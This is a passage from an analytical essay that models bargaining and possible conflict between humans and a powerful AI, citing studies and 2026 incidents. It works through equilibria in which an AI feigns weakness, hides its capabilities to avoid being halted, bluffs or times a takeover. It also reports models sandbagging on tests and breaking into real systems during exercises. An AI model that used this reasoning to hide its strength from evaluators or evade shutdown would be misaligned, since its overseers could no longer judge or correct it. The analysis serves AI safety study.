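An AI might test itself by running copies against a replica of human defences, or by trying out part of a plan on a small scale. If it has enough computing power to do this easily, it will always do it, and shared ignorance of its strength will not last. Humans could respond by monitoring its computing to make secret tests harder. But in the example, raising the cost of a test from almost nothing to 6% of everything in dispute nearly doubles the chance of conflict. To prevent it, humans would have to raise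 the cost above 6%.

Tests that humans could observe might work better, because both sides would learn the same thing. Gibilisco and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also assume that a test reveals the exact chance of winning. An AI might learn from a rehearsal that it can break into a network, but not how humans would react.

### Do language models know what they can do?

An AI that does not test itself must rely on its own judgment of its strength. Suppose its true chance of winning is 0.55, as humans believe, but the AI thinks it is 0.8. If each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, the AI will demand at least 0.7 and humans will give up at most 0.65. The AI fights and gets 0.45 on average, when it could have settled for as much as 0.65.

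Researchers have measured how well language models predict their own success at tasks, which is narrower than whether they know their own strength. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances before attempting each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

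In their second experiment, they offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted bad bets. Humans who underrate an AI can make the same kind of mistake when their estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold k.

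Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. None of the models fully overcame its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues had turned off the models' hidden reasoning for these two experiments, but models that could reason did no better in a third experiment on longer tasks.

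Models also misjudge work they have already finished. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and had a separate instance of the same model judge whether each solution would work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Telling the judging instances to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

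*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) also found a very large gap between a model's estimated and actual success. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, then removed 13 unsuitable ones. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, since it would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underrated. The estimates were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. An AI with this kind of judgment might correctly pick its best plan of attack and still be badly wrong about whether the plan would work.

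Overconfidence varies a lot between models, and some newer or stronger ones are less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected models' forecasts of their own success before they attempted command-line tasks. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On factual questions, the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well as the single human tester and far better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

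Some models underrate their own work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to score their work after rebuilding computer programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by about 20 points on average, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10. An AI that underrated its strength in the same way would accept less than it could get, making conflict with humans less likely.

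The results on factual questions are less reassuring for a conflict with humans, which would be long and unfamiliar. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that models' average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, while their success rate was 31%. An AI that overestimated itself that much might attempt a takeover too early and fail. But an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably be much stronger than these models, and it might judge itself better.

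Overconfidence also complicates the case against secret tests. In the model by Gibilisco and colleagues, the AI's initial estimate of its strength is right on average, so a test is as likely to raise that estimate as to lower it. A test would more often lower an overconfident AI's estimate, and if the AI learned from failure as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, it could become more willing to settle.

### Would an AI give ground in a crisis?

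An AI with an accurate estimate of its strength might still refuse to back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and could be anything from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

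No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they conceded nothing even when they were losing. Threats did little to change this, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

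The models also rated their own judgment during the games, and recognising a weakness did not always make them more careful. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. In another, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

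GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, where it became far more aggressive. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

The games are weaker evidence on whether an AI would refuse a good settlement. In them, a side that conceded gave something up with no guarantee that the other side would stop, whereas in the bargaining model a concession ends the dispute. Every game also had a winner, and the models lost nothing real when their imaginary countries suffered. Payne wrote the roles they played, and some stressed the dangers of looking weak. The models' choices may also reflect what people have written about nuclear crises more than any goals of their own.

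Both leaders were also language models, so the games cannot show how a model would treat human opponents or whether those humans would give way. Lamparth and colleagues, whom Payne cites, found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all the games in English and asks whether models might show more restraint in other languages.

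## Would an AI show its strength, hide it or bluff?

An AI with a good estimate of its strength still has to decide how much of that strength to let humans see. In the ultimatum model, the AI could only accept or fight, so it had no such choice. If the AI makes its own demands, or knows that humans are testing it, humans will treat its behaviour as evidence of its strength, and it can choose its behaviour accordingly.

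### Showing strength

An AI can't convince humans that it is strong just by saying so. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if a weak side would not take it even to convince its opponent that it is strong.

Running a risk of war can be a costly signal. In the earlier example, a strong AI wins with probability 0.8, a weak one with probability 0.3, and a conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose the AI now makes the only demand. To avoid a fight, humans would give up as much as 0.9 if they knew the AI was strong, but at most 0.4 if they knew it was weak.

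If humans always granted a demand for 0.9, weak AIs would make it as well. To deter them, humans have to refuse it at least five times in seven. A weak AI then expects no more than 0.40 from the large demand, which it could get safely by asking for 0.4. A strong AI has less to fear from a refusal. It expects 0.76 from the large demand, so it takes the risk. (Humans are willing to refuse that often only because granting 0.9 leaves them with 0.1, the same as fighting a strong AI.)

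Humans now learn exactly how strong the AI is, but 71% of strong AIs end up in a fight. If humans refused the demand less often, it would stop being convincing evidence that the AI is strong.

A strong AI could instead try to prove its strength by destroying something valuable, but this works badly if the loss hurts strong and weak AIs equally. A weak AI would gain 0.5 by passing for a strong one, so a strong AI would have to destroy something worth at least 0.5 to keep weak ones from gaining by copying it. That would leave it with at most 0.4, less than the 0.7 it could get by fighting.

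*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) lists other signals that states use. A leader can make a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, stake the country's reputation on carrying out a threat, or create a danger of accidental war. An AI has no voters, and it may have no reputation from earlier crises to lose. Slantchev also cites a model in which troop movements discourage bluffing because they are expensive, and win concessions because they improve the odds of victory. An AI might send a similar signal by openly acquiring data centres, though humans could easily take this for the start of an attack.

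### Feigned weakness in Korea

A strong side may prefer to look weak. Slantchev's example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, which divided North and South Korea, or go on and unify the country by force. They concluded that China was very unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw none of the preparations they would have expected. China had not mobilised its economy, readied Beijing for air raids or sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River.

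By late November, China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea along mountain roads, but American commanders still believed that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers hid themselves, their animals and their equipment by day, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to bring the troops home by Christmas, but a massive Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

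The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to keep UN forces away from its border, an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded them to stop. Slantchev argues that China also had to consider what would happen if they kept advancing. UN aircraft could have destroyed troops they could see, and the United States could have prepared for a bigger war. China's threats were therefore vague, and at one point it asked only that American troops stay south of the 38th parallel, which left the South Koreans free to cross.

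Slantchev built his model to explain this case, so the case is not independent evidence for it. He also accepts that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China lost little by acting in secret.

### How feigned weakness works

In Slantchev's model, the side with the secret makes one demand. If the other side refuses, it chooses whether to prepare for the fight or fight unprepared. For humans facing an AI, preparing might mean disconnecting networks or posting guards at power stations. Suppose the two kinds of AI are equally likely and fighting costs each side 0.05. Preparing costs humans another 0.2 and changes the AI's chance of winning as follows.

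| | Humans unprepared | Humans prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strong AI | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Preparing is worthwhile for the humans only if it improves their chances by more than 0.2. It improves them by 0.1 against a weak AI and by 0.4 against a strong one, so the humans prepare if they think the probability that the AI is strong is above one third.

Humans would grant the AI at most 0.35 if they knew it was weak, and 0.75 if they knew it was strong. But a strong AI that asks for 0.75 reveals its strength. If humans refuse, the AI has to fight them when they are prepared, which is worth only 0.45 to it, compared with 0.85 when they are unprepared.

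The equilibrium that Slantchev considers most plausible has a strong AI feigning weakness half the time:

- A weak AI always demands 0.55, and humans always accept.
- A strong AI demands 0.55 half the time and 0.75 the other half. Humans refuse the larger demand two times in three, and prepare before they fight.

Humans who hear a demand for 0.55 think there is a one in three chance that the AI is strong, because half of the strong AIs and all of the weak ones make that demand. At those odds, they expect to keep 0.45 by fighting, the same as by accepting. A strong AI also does equally well with either demand. Demanding 0.75 gives it a two in three chance of a fight worth 0.45 and a one in three chance of getting 0.75, which averages 0.55, the same as it gets from the lower demand.

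Conflict happens in one case in six, and only when a strong AI has shown its strength. A strong AI can also feign weakness by making a modest demand, so humans cannot safely treat such a demand as a sign of weakness. As a result, they concede too much to weak AIs, which get 0.55 instead of 0.35.

This peace depends on humans having time to prepare once an attack begins, an assumption that fits armies better than AIs. A strong AI that has just settled for 0.55 could get 0.85 by fighting unprepared humans. Slantchev argues that it will not attack, because attacking would reveal its strength and humans would then prepare. States often need weeks to mobilise for a large war, which gives their rivals time to react. An AI that could finish sabotaging its target before humans reacted would have no reason to keep the settlement.

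A strong AI can also feign weakness to provoke a fight. Suppose preparing lowers humans' payoff by only 0.12, and a strong AI would still beat prepared humans 60% of the time. The modest demand falls to 0.41, which is worse for a strong AI than fighting even prepared humans. It will make that demand only if humans refuse it about a third of the time and then fight unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war. Korea looks more like this case, since the United States ignored a modest demand and entered a fight it had not prepared for.

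The formula implies that a strong AI feigns weakness most often when humans already doubt that it is strong. If they put the chance that it is strong at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it feigns weakness three quarters of the time, and if they put it at 0.8, only an eighth of the time. (Slantchev states the opposite in one sentence of his draft, but his own derivative agrees with these figures.) This equilibrium exists only if humans put the chance that the AI is strong above one third.

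A strong AI feigns weakness less often when the reward for deception is bigger, because humans become quicker to prepare. If its chance of beating unprepared humans rises from 0.9 to 0.95, it feigns weakness 40% of the time instead of 50%.

Reducing the burden of preparing also makes feigned weakness less common, but it makes conflict more likely. If that burden is 0.16 instead of 0.2, a strong AI feigns weakness only a quarter of the time. But the modest demand drops to 0.47, so asking for more becomes more tempting, and humans have to refuse the large demand 92% of the time. The overall chance of conflict roughly doubles, from 17% to 35%.

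A side that has feigned weakness also loses a source of information. Fey and Ramsay's rational side treats its opponent's willingness to fight as a warning that the opponent may be strong. But an AI that has persuaded humans that it is weak will expect them to be confident, so it can dismiss their willingness to fight as a result of its own deception. If the humans really were strong, the AI would be slow to notice.

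### Hiding capability to avoid a halt

An AI may hide what it can do even if it never intends to fight. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that humans evaluate before deciding whether to let it continue. The AI is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with humans or misaligned. A highly capable AI can show its capability or hide it at some loss to itself, and the evaluation has a fixed probability of catching an AI that hides.

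Mohseni's Proposition 6 is that every highly capable AI hides, aligned or not, if the cost of hiding is less than

(1 - probability of detection) × (value to the AI of continuing).

If continuing is worth 1 to a highly capable AI and the evaluation catches half of the AIs that hide their strength, it hides whenever what it gives up to hide is worth less than 0.5. It is no worse off if caught, because humans would also have halted it if it had been honest.

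The result needs several conditions:

- Humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, because the average harm from misaligned ones outweighs the benefit from aligned ones.
- Capability and alignment are independent, so a capable AI is no more or less likely to be aligned than any other.
- Neither side chooses its action at random.
- Highly capable AIs are not too common.

The last condition matters because humans know that some of the AIs that look weak are hiding their strength. Suppose humans gain 1 by letting a less capable AI continue and lose 3, on average, by letting a highly capable one continue. If they have a 50% chance of detecting an AI that hides its strength, they will let weak-looking AIs continue as long as no more than 40% of all AIs are highly capable. Above 40%, they would halt the weak-looking ones too, so hiding would gain the AI nothing. Mohseni shows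 that in that case no equilibrium exists without randomising.

If 30% of AIs are highly capable, humans would average 0.70 with honest evaluations but only 0.25 when capable AIs hide their strength. Humans halt the capable AIs they catch and unknowingly let the others continue.

Mohseni concludes that hiding capability is not evidence of misalignment. That follows only because aligned and misaligned AIs in the model face the same penalty for hiding and both want to continue operating. An aligned AI that strongly disliked deceiving people would in effect face a larger penalty. It might show what it could do and be halted, while a misaligned AI hid and continued. Hiding would then be evidence of misalignment, and the policy of halting every capable AI would remove the honest ones first.

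Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a reason to hide its strength. Humans would then need other grounds, such as evidence about the AI's goals, which may be harder to get. Better detection would also discourage hiding. If an evaluation caught 90% of AIs that hid, hiding would gain them only 0.1, and any AI that lost more than that by hiding would be honest.

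The AI in Mohseni's model hides its capability, which is only part of its strength, and the model doesn't include a fight. But hiding lets the AI keep running when humans would otherwise have halted it, and they may later have to bargain with it while believing it is weak.

### Bluffing

A weak AI has the opposite motive, and may bluff by making the demand that a strong AI would make.

Slantchev's model has equilibria of this kind too. If humans put the chance that the AI is strong at only 0.2, and the other numbers stay as in the table above, a strong AI always demands 0.55. A weak AI makes the same demand half the time and otherwise asks for 0.35, which humans always grant. Humans refuse the demand for 0.55 two-thirds of the time.

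Bluffs are limited because they stop working if they become too common. If every weak AI asked for 0.55, humans would learn nothing from the demand and would always refuse, because the chance of facing a strong AI would still be only one in five. If no weak AI asked for it, humans would know the demand came from a strong AI and would always accept, so every weak AI would want to bluff. When half of the weak AIs bluff, humans put the chance of facing a strong one at one third and are equally willing to accept or fight.

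A weak AI must also find the risk of bluffing acceptable. There is a two in three chance that humans call its bluff, in which case it has to fight and expects only 0.25. Otherwise it gets 0.55. On average it gets 0.35, the same as if it had been honest. If humans refused less often, weak AIs would bluff more.

When humans can't tell how strong an AI is, bluffing leads to both concessions and conflict. A third of the bluffs succeed, and humans give a weak AI 0.20 more than they would if they knew its strength. The rest end in fights that both sides would have avoided with better information. Overall, 40% of disputes end in conflict, and the AI is weak in two thirds of those conflicts.

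Slantchev thinks bluffing is less plausible than feigned weakness when both could occur. In the bluffing equilibrium, humans must always refuse demands above 0.55, even though they refuse 0.55 itself only some of the time. Otherwise a strong AI could demand more and separate itself from the bluffers. At a prior of 0.2, however, the feigned-weakness equilibrium does not exist with these numbers.

A side can also look stronger than it is without making a false statement. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck in plain view, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The American technology was far superior but looked less impressive. An AI that writes fluently about strategy might likewise seem better at it than it is.

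Whether an AI would rather look strong or weak depends largely on how humans respond to strength. A weak AI has a reason to bluff if humans would concede to a strong one, but a strong AI has a reason to hide its strength if they would prepare for a fight or switch it off. While developers can still shut a system down easily, it probably has more reason to hide than to bluff. Bluffing becomes more attractive once humans doubt that they could stop the AI, because they might then make concessions to avoid a fight.

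### Could an AI prove its strength without fighting?

People who share Barnett's view that humans and AIs would compromise can reply that a strong AI could demonstrate what it can do. If the demonstration were convincing, weak AIs could not copy it, and humans would offer terms the strong AI could accept.

An AI can show some capabilities by producing results that others can check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker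 version of the scheme and seeing whether it forges signatures. The AES result, a subtle speed-up, is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

An AI could prove that it can forge digital signatures by signing messages that humans chose, without handing over any code. But that would prove only one capability, not its overall strength.

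Other demonstrations would do harm. An AI that wanted to prove it could shut down a power grid might have to shut one down, and people could die. Humans might reasonably see that as the start of a conflict. A small or simulated demonstration would be safer but less convincing, since a real defender might react differently.

A demonstration can also destroy the advantage it reveals. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that work only while they stay secret. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept quiet about it for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to find. A spy ring revealed the secret anyway, and the United States needed years to recover some of the lost ability. A government that hides such a capability deters nobody with it, one that announces it without proof may not be believed,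 and one that proves it risks losing it.

An AI whose plan relied on an unpatched flaw in a network would have the same problem. Suppose it would win with probability 0.7 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. It proves its strength by exploiting one flaw, humans fix that flaw, and its chance of winning falls to 0.65. If humans then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they will offer 0.55, just enough to stop it from fighting. It could have expected 0.60 from fighting before the fix, so it would have done better to stay quiet.

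If the two sides instead split the gains from peace equally, the AI would get 0.65 and the demonstration would be worthwhile. Humans who want a strong AI to reveal its strength therefore can't use what they learn to push it down to the least it would accept. Mohseni makes a similar point about halting, where humans also discourage honesty by using it against the AI.

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that they are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability with a similar one and when the rival may struggle to counter it. On that logic, an AI would be more likely to reveal one of a hundred flaws it knew of than a single irreplaceable plan. Humans would then see demonstrations mostly from AIs with many other capabilities in reserve.

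A side may also be able to show that something works while concealing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false information about the technology. According to Green and Long's 2017 article, the CIA had no evidence in 1988 of a Soviet system that could counter these aircraft. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can also lead rivals to spend money countering something they only half understand. An AI could similarly use a demonstration to draw human defenders towards a threat that mattered less to its plans.

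Secrecy can make a weapon less effective, Holmes notes, because people who never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly. An AI that hid its abilities completely would have few chances to rehearse, so it might be less sure of its own strength.

A successful demonstration shows only the minimum that an AI can do. That may be enough for a strong AI that wants better terms, since humans need only believe that it is strong enough to justify them. It is much less useful to humans who want to know whether they can safely refuse an AI, because they cannot infer from a modest demonstration, or from none, that the AI can do no more. Slantchev draws the same conclusion about states that fail to send a costly signal.

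### A secret that a third party confirmed

Events in December 2026 offer an analogy, although companies, rather than the AI models themselves, disclosed the capabilities, and no AI was bargaining. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said, without giving details, that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

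Outsiders could not check any of this themselves, but other people vouched for it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* (Arab News) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal".

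A trusted third party can thus make a claim of strength believable without publishing the method behind it. This avoids the problem Green and Long describe, in which others don't believe an announcement made without proof. It seems to have worked here, since Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that backed the government's call to move to newer encryption standards.

The public still learned only that the weaknesses were real, not how serious they were or what else the models could do. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* mentions rumours that someone had broken RSA, one of the best-known encryption methods. When people hear that a secret capability exists, some will imagine the worst, so an AI might win larger concessions by leaving its limits vague than by proving exactly what it could do.

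The disclosure also prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward their own systems' move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Replacing cryptography across the whole internet takes much longer than patching a single program, so this sort of weakness would stay useful for some time after its discoverer revealed it.

The NSA may also have asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appeared to be continuing, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the report is right, revealing a capability led to a request to stop, as an AI in Mohseni's model would expect.

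An AI in a dispute with humanity would find it harder to get such help. The companies were warning a government they wanted to protect, and the British agency trusted its American partner. An AI would need an examiner that humans believed and that would keep its secrets from them. A human examiner would face strong pressure to reveal those secrets, and humans might not believe another AI. *Agenda*, a proposal for research on trade with partly misaligned AIs, treats this as a central obstacle, because a fair deal may require an AI to disclose its capabilities or plans, which humans could then use against it.

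## How well can people judge an AI's strength, and which way do they err?

Humans have to estimate an AI's strength before they can choose an offer, whether the AI shows its strength, hides it or bluffs. Most of their evidence comes from tests, which don't directly measure p, the AI's chance of winning. Tests cover only some tasks, so the AI may be much better or worse at others. And even someone who knew exactly what an AI could do would still have to work out whether it could beat people who were trying to stop it.

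Goldstein gives seven reasons why an AI is harder to judge than a human adversary, three of which mainly concern its capability. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have serious flaws. AI systems are opaque because their strategies emerge from training and aren't written by programmers. They also behave surprisingly in settings unlike those where developers tested them.

The other four concern the fight itself. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, they might fight over data and networks instead of territory, a weapon that harms one side might not harm the other, and AIs make decisions far faster than people. Goldstein's sources on the flaws of benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and both the tests and the models have changed a lot since then.

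### From test scores to capability

Goldstein's main example is the multiple-choice test, since there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. The best-known measure today is instead based on how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time at which that chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

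In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

An AI's strength is hard to judge partly because there are few long tasks to test it on. METR's (2026) expanded test set in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

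The human completion times are another weak point. People vary in how long they take, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as that variation would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At METR's latest doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's tests therefore give a better idea of how fast AI is improving than of how good it is, but humans need to know how good an AI is to decide what to offer it.

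The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR gives the models it tests self-contained problems with clear criteria for success, and warns that the models did worse on messier ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's own agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Succeeding about half the time on tasks of that length implies a horizon roughly a tenth as long as METR's best figure, although the models and the ways of estimating human time differ. Success rates also ranged by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

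In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam estimates that models can do tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate these lengths by factors of 33 and 41. Some of this gap arises because METR times human testers who are new to each project. By one estimate Naam mentions, an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave an overstatement by a factor of three or four.

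Models seem weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. People who judged an AI's general ability by its skill at mathematics would probably overrate it.

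Tests can also underestimate a model's strength. Models have sometimes underperformed without disclosing it, as OpenAI reported in November 2026, so a poor result does not prove that a model is weak.

Recent incidents support Goldstein's point about surprising behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

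Such behaviour can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed.

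These records make Goldstein's worry about opaque systems somewhat less serious, because developers can read what a model did even if they cannot see why. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. But searching afterwards helps only if the model has not already done too much damage.

### What outside reviewers could conclude

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

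The conclusion that these models were safe therefore depends heavily on having judged their capabilities correctly. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the models for this review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

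Greater access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

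Goldstein's worry that humans and AIs would read the same evidence differently seems reasonable, given how hard it is for human experts who share methods and data to settle what an AI can do. The public had much less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about acceleration.

### From capability to the chance of winning

A conflict would have several features that METR's tasks lack. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. An AI that tried to disable a power grid would face engineers working to keep the grid running. The AI might have limited computing power, and a single mistake could alert people able to shut it down. A high score on METR's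 tasks therefore probably overstates how well an AI would do against opponents.

An AI that fails at long tasks even when nobody is resisting it is unlikely to carry out a takeover that depends on such tasks. A low score on the benchmark is therefore reassuring, provided the AI was trying, and Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will pose serious risks. It is still not possible to tell from a high score whether the AI would win a conflict.

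The lack of a track record, one of Goldstein's four reasons about the fight itself, is as strong a reason as ever. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack, which is a little evidence about fighting over networks. But a break-in during a test is weak evidence of how an AI would do in a long contest with defenders who know they are under attack. It also doesn't show how well an AI could protect the data centres and power supplies it needs, or whether weapons designed for use against people would work on it.

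The difference in speed between AIs and humans now looks easier to estimate than Goldstein suggests. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps, whereas Goldstein imagines AIs making decisions in nanoseconds. An AI could gain more by running many copies at once, but humans could estimate that advantage from the computing power it controls. Some parts of a conflict, such as building weapons or repairing power lines, would take time however quickly the AI made decisions.

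A forecast about radiologists shows how someone can overrate what an AI's skill will achieve. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that within about five years computers would read medical scans better than people and the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion article, quotes Hinton's recent admission that this was "way early". He explained that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans. By Hinton's count, regulators have since approved about a hundred AI systems that interpret scans, so he was much closer on the technology than on what would happen to radiologists. Someone might make a similar mistake by concluding from an AI's hacking skill that it could defeat a government, overlooking everything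 else the AI would need to do.

### Forecasts have mostly been too low

People have consistently underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, was also far off on two benchmarks, FrontierMath for mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro for programming.

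| Subject of the forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
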